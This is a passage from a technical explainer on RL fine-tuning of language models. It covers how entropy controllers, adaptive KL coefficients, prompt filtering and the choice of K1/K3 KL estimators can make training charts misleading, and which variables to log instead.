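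Petrenko and colleagues found that preserving entropy has a benefit that appears only in later training. They trained models on mathematics and then on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates simulated apps. Models that kept their entropy while training on mathematics learned much more from AppWorld than models whose entropy GRPO had reduced.

### A steady entropy while the model learns

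Success rates from Wang and colleagues show what information an entropy chart loses when entropy is held at a target. They sampled eight answers to each training prompt and counted the prompts for which all eight were correct.

| Epoch | GRPO: entropy | GRPO: all correct | SCOPE-RL: entropy | SCOPE-RL: all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.192 | 10.5% | 0.310 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 0.151 | 16.3% | 0.418 | 16.1% |
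| 3 | 0.135 | 18.4% | 0.403 | 22.5% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 22.4% | 0.430 | 26.5% |

Under GRPO, entropy fell as the model learned, so a drop in entropy was a rough sign of progress. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found performance rises predictably, along an exponential curve, as entropy falls. Under SCOPE-RL, entropy barely moved after the second epoch while the share of prompts with eight correct answers rose from 16% to 27%, so the flat curve did not mean that learning had stopped.

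Here the entropy curve hid an improvement. None of these experiments includes a run where controlled entropy hid a failure, but the thermostat argument implies that this is possible. A bug that Petrenko and colleagues found suggests how it might happen. Common training software rounded the logarithms of probabilities to a coarse 16-bit format before comparing the new policy with the old one, which made the ratio of new to old probabilities too large on average. GRPO and its relatives cap this ratio, so training stopped raising the probability of rare tokens sooner than it should have, and entropy fell faster. One series of runs went from collapsing entropy to rapidly rising entropy after the rounding was fixed and the runs switched to a more precise 16-bit format.

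The falling entropy curve was partly caused by a numerical fault. If a controller had been holding entropy at its initial value, the curve might have stayed flat, and the fault would have shown up only as larger corrections by the controller. This is an inference from the control argument, as the study did not test it.

Much can still change when an average is well controlled. Wang and colleagues control the mean entropy per token, which they note generally differs from the entropy of whole answers when answers vary in length. At 0.4 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has about 400 nats of entropy and a 2,000-token answer about 800. An agent's reasoning can also stop depending on its prompt while its entropy stays level, a failure known as template collapse.

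### Logging the controller's effort

For EntroPIC, the algebra identifies the variable to log. In a simplified model of training, Yang and colleagues write the change in entropy per step as

$$\Delta H = -C_0\,\alpha + D,$$

where $C_0$ is the strength of the controller's influence and $D$ is a drift that arises when the samples come from a slightly older version of the model. When the entropy has settled, $\Delta H = 0$ and so $\alpha = D/C_0$. If $C_0$ is 0.1 and training pushes entropy down by 0.005 nats per step, $\alpha$ settles at −0.05. If the push doubles, $\alpha$ settles at −0.10. The entropy ends up at its target in both cases, so only $\alpha$ reveals the difference.

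With proportional control alone, the drift would leave a permanent error in the entropy. For reused samples, Yang and colleagues therefore recommend the integral term, which removes the drift's remaining effect on the entropy. For fresh samples, their proof assumes that training has no drift of its own at the target, which is hard to reconcile with the steady fall of entropy in uncontrolled runs. Any such drift would enter the equation in the same way as $D$.

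They plot $\alpha$ beside the entropy, and in their runs $\alpha$ changed while the entropy stayed near the target. They did not test whether an unusual $\alpha$ predicts trouble. The size of $\alpha$ also depends on $C_0$, and therefore on the learning rate, so it is more useful for comparing stages of one run than for comparing different runs.

SCOPE-RL's controller is purely proportional, so the temperature it sets depends only on the latest entropy and can be calculated from a precise enough entropy curve. In the last three epochs of the table above, entropy averaged 0.40 to 0.43 against a default target of 0.5, which gives a temperature of about 1.07 to 1.10. The controller was therefore pushing entropy up throughout those epochs. A developer could see this from the gap between the curve and the target, but not from the curve's slope. Logging the temperature makes the gap harder to overlook.

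Other controllers adjust other quantities:

| Method | Variable to log | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-RL | Temperature of the extra samples | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| EntroPIC | Weight adjustment $\alpha$ | None in the rule |
| REPO-R (Petrenko and colleagues) | Strength $\zeta$ of a correction to the advantages | Magnitude from 0.0001 to 0.05 |
| ADAPO (Petrenko and colleagues) | Cap on how far a token's probability may rise in a round | 20% to 32% |
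| AEnt (Shen) | Coefficient $\lambda$ of the entropy bonus | A range that the designers choose |

Once a controller reaches its limit, it can't correct any more strongly, so any further disturbance changes the entropy. Some controllers reach their limits quickly. REPO-R starts with $\zeta = 0.001$ and doubles it in every iteration where entropy is below its initial value, so it reaches the maximum after six such iterations. ADAPO starts with a cap of 28%, multiplies it by 1.05 each time, and reaches its maximum after three increases.

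AEnt is a milder case because Shen controls the entropy within a band. Shen measures entropy over only the model's more probable tokens, so the model isn't rewarded for giving probability to nonsensical ones. While the entropy is inside the band, $\lambda$ stays constant and the reading can move freely. Below the band, $\lambda$ rises at every step in proportion to the shortfall, and above it, $\lambda$ falls in proportion to the excess. The coefficient therefore accumulates past deviations from the band, much like EntroPIC's integral term.

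A target can also move. Friedman's thermostat had a "gradually declining temperature", and Chen and colleagues designed a similar declining target for entropy. In one of their strategies, the entropy oscillates between a floor, at 20% of its initial value, and a ceiling that declines linearly from the initial value to the floor. When the entropy reaches the floor, the program changes its limits on probability updates to raise it, and when the entropy passes the ceiling, the program switches to limits that lower it. With an initial entropy of 0.5, the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.3 halfway through. Much of the resulting decline comes from the schedule, though it might look like the model is gradually becoming more certain. The share of steps that the program spends raising entropy would be more informative than the decline itself.

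Two of the other strategies change the limits based only on the step number. These schedules affect the entropy but do not hold it at a target, so the measured entropy still changes when the model's behavior changes.

### The adaptive KL coefficient

Before entropy, the quantity that developers held at a target was KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained language models on human preferences in 2019, used a penalty whose coefficient $\beta$ changed during training to keep the model at a chosen distance from the original. A simple rule of this type is

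$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + k\,\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}\right).$$

With $k = 0.1$, a KL that is 20% above the target raises $\beta$ by 2%. The stronger penalty pulls the model back toward the original, and $\beta$ falls if the model gets too close.

In the toy color model, with a reward of 1 for red and a KL target of 0.37 nats, $\beta$ settles at 0.46 and the model answers red 90% of the time. If someone then raises the reward for red to 2, training with $\beta$ still at 0.46 would take the model to 99% red and a KL of 0.63 nats. The controller instead doubles $\beta$ to 0.91, which brings the model back to 90% red and 0.37 nats, so the KL chart shows at most a brief bump.

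When a controller holds KL at a target, $\beta$ is therefore the variable to log. By the control argument, a bug that would otherwise have raised KL sharply should first appear as a rising $\beta$, although the example above is a calculation, not an experiment. The direction of the drift needs a different check, because 0.37 nats of movement toward better answers gives the same KL as 0.37 nats toward flattery and may need the same $\beta$. Comparing the outputs would distinguish the two.

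Recent training methods have largely moved away from this arrangement. Petrenko and colleagues cite evidence that a KL penalty limits how much a model can learn, and they list several responses. Some projects, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drop the penalty entirely. Another ignores it for some tokens, and a third keeps it but periodically resets the reference model, which creates a separate measurement problem. When the penalty is dropped, no controller acts on KL, so KL can again reveal unusual drift if someone still computes it.

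### Success rates after filtering

A sampling rule can hold a reading in place without any feedback. In GRPO, if all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. DAPO therefore uses dynamic sampling, which discards such prompts and draws new ones until the batch is full. The batch's success rate then covers only prompts with both correct and wrong answers, rather than all the prompts drawn.

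Consider a pool with three kinds of prompts, at two points in a training run:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model never solves | 50% | 10% |
| Prompts it solves half the time | 40% | 40% |
| Prompts it always solves | 10% | 50% |
| True success rate | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Success rate in the filtered batch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of prompts discarded | 60% | 60% |

The model has improved greatly, yet the filtered batch has the same success rate as before. (The table ignores the less than 1% of cases in which eight answers to a prompt that the model solves half the time are all correct or all wrong.) The total share of discarded prompts is also unchanged, because the all-correct share rises from 10% to 50% while the all-wrong share falls from 50% to 10%. The improvement is visible when these two shares are reported separately.

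Logging these two shares is enough to recover the true rate. If $a$ is the share of prompts with all answers correct, $k$ the share that the filter keeps, and $b$ the success rate among those it keeps, then

$$\text{true success rate} = a + k\,b.$$

In the example this gives $0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ early on and $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ later.

A pool with prompts of every difficulty gives a less extreme result. Suppose the model's success rates on individual prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7 early in training and 0.7 and 0.3 later. The true average again rises from 0.3 to 0.7. With eight answers per prompt, the filtered batch's success rate rises from 0.43 to 0.57, only about a third of the true improvement. The share of prompts with all eight answers correct rises from 8% to 41%.

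Both pools are invented, but the counts from Wang and colleagues show how the shares change in practice. Over four epochs of GRPO, the all-wrong share went from 41% to 40%, while the all-correct share rose from 11% to 22%. Under SCOPE-RL, the all-wrong share fell from 42% to 32% and the all-correct share rose from 9% to 27%. A filter like DAPO's would have discarded 52% of prompts at the start of either run. By the end, it would have discarded 62% under GRPO but only about 58% under SCOPE-RL, even though SCOPE-RL had improved more. The discarded total is therefore a poor substitute for the two separate shares.

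These counts don't include the success rate among mixed prompts. If that rate was 0.5 throughout, the overall rate rose from 0.35 to 0.41 under GRPO and from 0.34 to 0.48 under SCOPE-RL. The 0.48 is slightly uncertain because the shares published for that epoch add up to 101%.

SCOPE-RL filters its extra samples to keep only correct answers, so their success rate is always 100%. The program uses the previous step's success rate to estimate how many answers it must generate to get 64 correct ones. It needs about 213 at a success rate of 0.3 and about 91 at 0.7, so a developer could track the model's progress by the number of attempts.

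## Stable entropy while an agent's reasoning stops depending on its input

At each turn, a language-model agent reads what has happened so far, writes some reasoning and takes an action, such as moving a piece or searching the web. The reward depends mostly on the actions and their results, so developers watch entropy for signs of trouble in the reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such agents, recommends logging entropy from the first step. Its example is a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. *Long-MDR* (2026), a training system for research agents, returns to an earlier checkpoint when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising.

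A trigger like that fires only when entropy falls. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called *template collapse*, in which entropy can stay high. The agent's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next, but it no longer depends on the task.

### Variety within an input and between inputs

Let $X$ be everything the agent has read by a given turn and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. A standard identity splits the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

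$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the reasoning texts pooled over all inputs, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy of the texts for a single input. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much a text reveals about the input it was written for, and it is zero when the reasoning does not depend on the input.

Training software computes entropy from the model's next-token probabilities, which are always conditional on the input. The expected entropies of all the tokens in a text sum to $H(Z \mid X)$, and the usual chart shows its per-token average. The software never compares texts written for different inputs, so the calculation doesn't include $I(X;Z)$.

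Suppose an agent meets four puzzles equally often. The table shows four ways it might reason about them, each labeled with the name Wang, Gui and colleagues use.

| Pattern | Behavior | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Picks at random among four texts written for that puzzle | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Template collapse | Picks at random among the same four stock texts for any puzzle | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
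| Compressed reasoning | Always writes the same text for a given puzzle, and a different one for each puzzle | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Low-entropy collapse | Writes one text for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diverse agent and the template agent both have a logged entropy of 1.39 nats, although the template agent could write its reasoning without looking at the puzzle. The compressed agent does read the puzzle, but its logged entropy is zero, so a developer who went by entropy would prefer the template agent. Pooling the texts over all puzzles doesn't distinguish these two agents, because $H(Z)$ is 1.39 nats for both.

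### Scoring each text against every prompt

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. The model calculates how probable each reasoning text would be under every prompt in the batch. *Retrieval accuracy* is the share of texts that are most probable under the prompt that produced them. With 64 prompts, an agent that ignores its input would score 1 in 64, or 1.56%. In the puzzle example, the diverse and compressed agents would score 100% and the template agent 25%.

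A continuous version takes the log-probability of a text under the prompt that produced it and subtracts the log of the text's average probability over all the prompts. For the diverse agent, this difference is $\ln\tfrac{1}{4} - \ln\tfrac{1}{16} = 1.39$, the correct mutual information. Both versions reuse samples from training and need no second model.

Before any adjustment for length, the estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of prompts (2.08 nats for a batch of eight), however strongly the reasoning depends on the input. It can also overstate that dependence. A text that began by copying out the puzzle would be easy to match to its prompt even if the rest were boilerplate.

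Wang, Gui and colleagues varied the strength of the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and a filter described below, then correlated each metric with task success across the runs. Mutual information was a better guide to success than entropy overall, but not good enough to replace measuring success directly. The best mutual-information measure had a moderate rank correlation with success, +0.39, while the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Some of the +0.39 may come from the filter, which tends to raise both mutual information and success. Among twelve variants of the filtering experiment on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the variant with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest retrieval accuracy (36%), and the one with the highest retrieval accuracy (91%) had the lowest success rate (16%).

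### Why input dependence might erode

The proposed explanation begins with the rewards. If every attempt at a prompt earns about the same reward, the attempts give the model little to learn from. Writing $g_{\text{task}}(x)$ for the part of the training gradient that comes from rewards on prompt $x$, Wang, Gui and colleagues show that

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)},$$

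where $C$ depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters. Cutting the variance of the reward by a factor of 100 therefore lowers this ceiling by a factor of 10.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't use the reward, so their gradients don't shrink when the task gradient does. Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the task gradient grew with reward variance, while the gradient from the two regularizers stayed about the same. For example, if the regularizers contribute a gradient of size 1 on every prompt and the task gradient shrinks from 9 to 1, the regularizers' share of the two sizes combined rises from 10% to 50%.

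The entropy bonus can then keep the reasoning varied while it depends less on the input. By the identity above, any change in mutual information equals the change in $H(Z)$ minus the change in $H(Z \mid X)$. The diverse agent in the table has 16 texts. If it started using all 16 for every puzzle, $H(Z \mid X)$ would double to 2.77, $H(Z)$ would stay at 2.77, and the mutual information would drop to zero. The bonus favors this change, which would look like an improvement on the entropy chart.

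The evidence for the role of reward variance is fairly good. In one experiment on Sokoban, four runs each learned from only a quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance:

| Prompts used | Success rate | Mutual-information proxy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

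Input dependence fell along with the variance. The run with the lowest-variance prompts had nearly as much entropy as the run with the highest-variance prompts, but about half the success rate.

The case against the regularizers is weaker. A KL penalty pulls the model toward a reference model whose reasoning depends on its prompts, and a theorem in the paper's appendix shows that a model close enough to the reference keeps nearly the same mutual information. In the training curves, mutual information fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline but held steady in the runs that used KL or entropy regularization as the intervention. If the regularizers were the main cause, those runs should have done worst.

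Noise in the rewards may also be a cause, at least under GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, scores of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 (1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others). An accidental difference of a hundredth of a point therefore leads to as large an update as a difference of a full point. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove a related result, that the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate can grow as the reward variance shrinks.

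### Filtering prompts by reward variance

Whatever the exact cause, the remedy is to learn from prompts whose rewards differ. *SNR-aware filtering* (signal-to-noise ratio) ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, usually 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the filter keeps only the first three, which account for 9 of the total 10. DAPO's dynamic sampling is milder and discards only the prompts with zero variance.

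Wang, Gui and colleagues tested the filter mainly on four tasks: Sokoban; FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice; MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems; and Countdown, an arithmetic game. Most of these tests used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives peak success rates without and with the filter for some of the tests.

| Model and method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
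|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 24.4% → 43.2% | 84.6% → 84.4% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 99.2% → 98.0% |

Much of the gain comes from Sokoban, where its size also depends on how the batch is divided. With the usual eight prompts and 16 attempts at each, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 13% to 17% without the filter and 24% to 38% with the 90% filter. With 32 prompts and four attempts at each, it reached 24.2% without the filter and 27.4% with it. The filter also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer samples went into the gradient computation.

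On FrozenLake, filtering prompts by reward variance lost its advantage once the researchers made 80% or more of the agent's moves random, because luck then produced most of the differences in reward. Filtering also has little basis for choosing among prompts when they all have similar variance, as in a GRPO run on FrozenLake where it lowered performance by 5 points.

### How far the entropy reading was fixed

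Entropy did change in these experiments. In the unfiltered runs it spiked while retrieval accuracy fell, and in the Sokoban comparison it was 2.76 without the filter and 1.64 with it. A developer watching only for falling entropy would not have been concerned, but *What Broke & Why* treats very high entropy as a sign of incoherence, so its readers might have been.

Entropy can expose some failures of agents. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents on household tasks and online shopping and saw entropy surge, subside and surge again. During the surges, the agents repeated sentences more often and chose product attributes that were not on the web page.

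The collapse was also incomplete. The unfiltered Sokoban run still had a retrieval accuracy of 54% at its best step, while chance was 12.5% because the main runs used eight prompts per batch. Its reasoning had become more generic but still contained a good deal of information about the puzzle.

Template collapse fits the definition of a fixed reading only partly. The per-step entropy of an image generator is the same for every model the run could produce. An agent's entropy depends on the model but measures the wrong component of variety, so this is mainly a problem of construct validity. It resembles the other cases because the entropy bonus raises the reading whether or not the reasoning depends on the input. With a small constant coefficient (0.001 in these runs), the bonus doesn't determine the value. A controller that held entropy at a target would come much closer to fixing the reading,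 because $H(Z \mid X)$ could then stay at the target while $I(X;Z)$ fell to zero. This is an inference from the identity, and *RAGEN-2* did not test it.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Entropy can also mislead by falling when nothing valuable has been lost. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, separated planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", from calculations and other routine text. They grouped planning phrases with similar meanings and computed *semantic entropy* from how often the model used each group. In several models, token entropy fell as the models became more certain of routine steps, while semantic entropy and accuracy rose. Routine tokens dominate average token entropy because they far outnumber planning tokens.

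Raising token entropy directly did not help much. Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 77.6% to 57.4% on the MATH500 benchmark, but raised it from 46.7% to 50.3% on the AMC23 benchmark.

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, are less optimistic about semantic variety. They stopped solutions to mathematics problems at 200 points, sampled 128 continuations from each, and grouped these by meaning. Reinforcement learning lowered the entropy over meanings by 0.17 nats in one model and 0.43 in another. The trained models still recovered better after the researchers inserted a misleading step.

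These findings may be compatible, because the two studies measure different things. Saha and colleagues measured variety from a single starting point, which is a form of $H(Z \mid X)$, while Wang, Xu and colleagues counted phrases over many solutions, which is closer to $H(Z)$. A model could use more kinds of plan overall and still consider fewer at any given point. Pooled semantic entropy would also miss template collapse, since an agent that used a wide range of planning phrases at random on every problem would score well. The selection method even favors phrases that recur across many problems.

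Average token entropy also mixes successes with failures. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of two sizes with six reinforcement learning methods and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of MATH500 problems. In all 12 trained models, failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones. Suppose failed answers average 0.4 nats and successful ones 0.2. If the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.26 even though neither kind of answer has become less varied.

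Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, therefore count only correct answers in their *effective entropy*,

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{y} r(y)\,\pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This prevents the model from earning a bonus for a variety of wrong answers. It is still a calculation for one prompt at a time, though, so it cannot show whether the agent would have written the same reasoning for a different one.

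## A KL penalty that reports drift but does not resist it

In the earlier cases, entropy could stay level while the model changed. A KL penalty can fail even when the KL curve is accurate, because the penalty may not, on average, pull the model back toward the reference at all. Whether this happens depends on how the software estimates KL from samples and where it puts the estimate.

### The K1 and K3 estimates

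The software samples an output $y$ from the policy and compares its probability under the two models. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, the two most common estimates are

$$\mathrm{K1} = -\log r, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The names come from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. K1 is the log-ratio from the toy color model, which was 0.59 for red and −1.61 for blue or green. K3 adds the term $r - 1$, whose average under the policy is zero. This keeps K3 from being negative and usually makes it less noisy. In the toy model, K3 is 0.14 for red and 2.39 for blue or green. Both estimates average 0.37 nats, the true KL. For a text, the software computes an estimate at each token and adds up the estimates.

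### Reward placement and loss placement

In the *reward* placement, the software treats the estimate as a plain number and subtracts $\beta$ times that number from the output's score. With K1 and $\beta = 0.25$, a red answer scores $1 - 0.25 \times 0.59 = 0.85$ and any other answer scores 0.40 instead of 0, so training favors red less. Early projects that trained language models on human feedback used K1 this way. In the *loss* placement, which GRPO popularized with K3, the software adds $\beta$ times the estimate to the quantity it minimizes and differentiates the estimate directly.

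The two placements compute different halves of the true gradient. Changing the model changes the estimate for a given output, and it also changes how often that output appears. For any estimate $k$,

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

a rule that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, state as a general theorem. The loss placement yields only the first term, because automatic differentiation takes the sampled text as given. The reward placement yields only the second.

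For K1, the first term is zero. The reference model is frozen, so its probability drops out when the software differentiates, leaving $\nabla \mathrm{K1} = \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The average of this under the policy is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always add up to one, so raising some must lower others by the same total. K1 in the loss therefore has an average gradient of zero for any $\beta$, model and reference. K1 in the reward gives exactly the right gradient on average, because the half of the gradient it omits averages to zero.

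### A case with two outcomes

If blue and green are combined into "not red", the toy model has only two outcomes. The policy is (0.9, 0.1), the reference is (0.5, 0.5), and the KL is still 0.368 nats. The model's only parameter is the logit $z$, and the probability of red is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At this policy, as $z$ increases, $\log \pi$ changes at a rate of 0.1 for red and −0.9 for not red.

The true KL gradient weights these rates by K1:

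$$0.9 \times 0.588 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-1.609) \times (-0.9) = 0.198.$$

Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive gradient here pulls the policy back toward the reference. With K1 in the loss, the rates are unweighted and their average is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. With K3 in the loss, each rate is multiplied by $1 - r$, which is 0.444 for red and −4 for not red, and the average is 0.4.

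The table adds a third estimate, K2, which is half the square of K1. The last column shows how often the model ends up answering red if the reward for red is 1 and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Penalty | Average value | Average gradient | Final share of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 | 98% |
| K1 in the loss | 0.368 | 0 | 100% |
| K2 in the loss | 0.285 | 0.198 | 98% |
| K3 in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 | 89% |
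| K3 in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 | 100% |

In the loss, K2 shows the wrong value on the chart but has the right effect on the model, the opposite of K1. K3 in the reward pushes the model away from the reference in this example. Its penalty is 2.39 for each answer other than red and only 0.14 for red, which makes red even more attractive. But with a reference at 10% red and a policy at 30%, the same penalty would pull the model back, though too weakly.

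The 0.4 is the correct gradient of a different divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which swaps the two models and equals 0.51 nats here. Shah and colleagues call this the forward KL and the usual penalty the reverse KL, though some other papers use "reverse" for the swapped version. The forward KL also has its minimum where the two models agree, so K3 in the loss does restrain the model, but it leads to a different compromise between staying close to the reference and increasing the reward.

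Tang and Munos (2025) call this restraint "completely incidental" in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. All of K3's average pull comes from the term $r - 1$, which is there to reduce noise. If a developer multiplies that term by a factor $\lambda$, the estimate stays correct on average for any $\lambda$, but the average pull scales with $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, K3 becomes K1 and the average pull vanishes.

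### What happened to language models

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They tried K1 and K3 in both placements with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and used fresh samples for every update.

Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength in both models. With K1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every strength except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for the strengths in between. Where Qwen was stable, it performed about as well as with no penalty, as the algebra predicts.

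Of the two stable arrangements, K1 in the reward produced better models than K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it had not trained on. These are relative gains, so 19% would lift a score of 50 to about 60. Llama gained more in mathematics (16%) than in the sciences (4%).

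Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default. However, their comparison matches $\beta$ but not the amount of restraint. In the two-outcome case, K3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as the true penalty at the same $\beta$, and weaker penalties did better in both arrangements. Some of the gain from correct gradients may therefore come from a difference in penalty strength. The forward KL stayed lower with K3 in the loss, although Shah and colleagues say this doesn't directly explain the scores.

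In theory, putting K3 in both the reward and the loss should restore the full gradient, and it does in the two-outcome case, where $0.400 - 0.202 = 0.198$. Consistent with the theory, Qwen trained this way beat the version with K3 in the loss alone. It also did best on the science questions of all the arrangements tested.

A KL penalty does not always help. When Shah and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. The penalty mattered more in *asynchronous* training, where samples come from a version of the model that is several updates old. On Countdown, the arithmetic game, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable, but K1 in the loss left it as unstable as it was with no penalty.

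### Why a term that averages zero can disrupt training

Not every run with K1 in the loss matched the run without a penalty, and Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because K1 adds variance. In the two-outcome case, the gradient from one sample is 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.3, larger than the true KL gradient of 0.198. Averaging over 100 samples reduces the noise to 0.03, but raising $\beta$ scales it back up.

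The algebra also shows what form the noise takes. The reward part of training multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ by the advantage $A$, and K1 in the loss subtracts $\beta \nabla \log \pi$. If the software averages both over tokens in the same way, the sum is

$$(A - \beta)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

so the penalty amounts to subtracting $\beta$ from every advantage. The reference model plays no part in it.

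Shah and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and computed each answer's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other four. If one answer is right, its advantage is 1 and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.25. With $\beta = 1$, these become 0 and −1.25. Training then stops reinforcing the right answer and strongly discourages the wrong ones, and the probability they lose can go to text that nobody sampled or scored. These effects would cancel over infinitely many batches from the same model, but each update uses a single batch, and the next batch comes from the updated model.

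Tang and Munos saw the result in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs and four samples per update. Reducing KL was the only objective, but KL rose when K1 was used in the loss. They attribute the rise to random drift in the parameters.

When samples are reused, the average gradient is no longer zero. Suppose a batch was sampled when the model produced 90% red, and an update has since raised this to 92%. The average gradient of K1 on the old batch is $0.90 - 0.92 = -0.02$, so the next update raises the share of red further, away from both the previous model and the reference. The entropy bonus in image generators had the same effect because both terms reduce to the logarithm of the model's own probability. Shah and colleagues report that training with K1 in the loss became more unstable when they split each batch over several updates.

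### What the developer sees

Training libraries usually plot KL whether or not the KL penalty restrains the model. TRL, a popular library, logs a value that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines as the average KL divergence between the model and its reference. This value is informative even with K1 in the loss because, unlike the per-step entropy of an image generator, it rises if the model drifts.

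The penalty's average force is fixed, and ordinary charts don't show it. If KL climbs to 0.4 nats and levels off with K1 in the loss, something other than the penalty has stopped it, perhaps that the model already earns nearly all the reward available. A developer looking at the curve could reasonably conclude that the reward and the penalty have balanced. A plot of the penalty itself, $\beta$ times KL, would also make the penalty look active.

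Comparing runs can reveal the problem. With a larger $\beta$, the model should reach the same reward with less drift. Tang and Munos found this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with a working penalty. With K1 in the loss, the model drifted furthest for a given reward, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The same experiment shows why K3 in the loss attracted less suspicion. At $\beta = 0.001$, it gave nearly the same reward for a given amount of drift as the correct gradient, because the two KL directions are almost equal when the models are close. The results differed when Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was very different from it at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced KL, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

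### Which libraries offered what

Tang and Munos warned in June 2025 that such mistakes might affect the TRL and Open Instruct libraries and the published pseudocode for GRPO. Kezhao Liu and colleagues similarly complain that developers chose estimates for their numerical accuracy and then used them as losses. They call K1 in the loss a "completely ineffective optimization signal" and show that K2 in the loss has the same gradient as K1 in the reward when samples are fresh.

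K1 is still available as a loss. verl is one of the most popular libraries, and its *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, lists K1 among the loss types. XTuner offers it too. By default, verl applies no KL penalty in either the reward or the loss, and its default loss type is K3. But the option named "kl" selects K1 in both places, which gives a correct penalty in the reward and no penalty in the loss.

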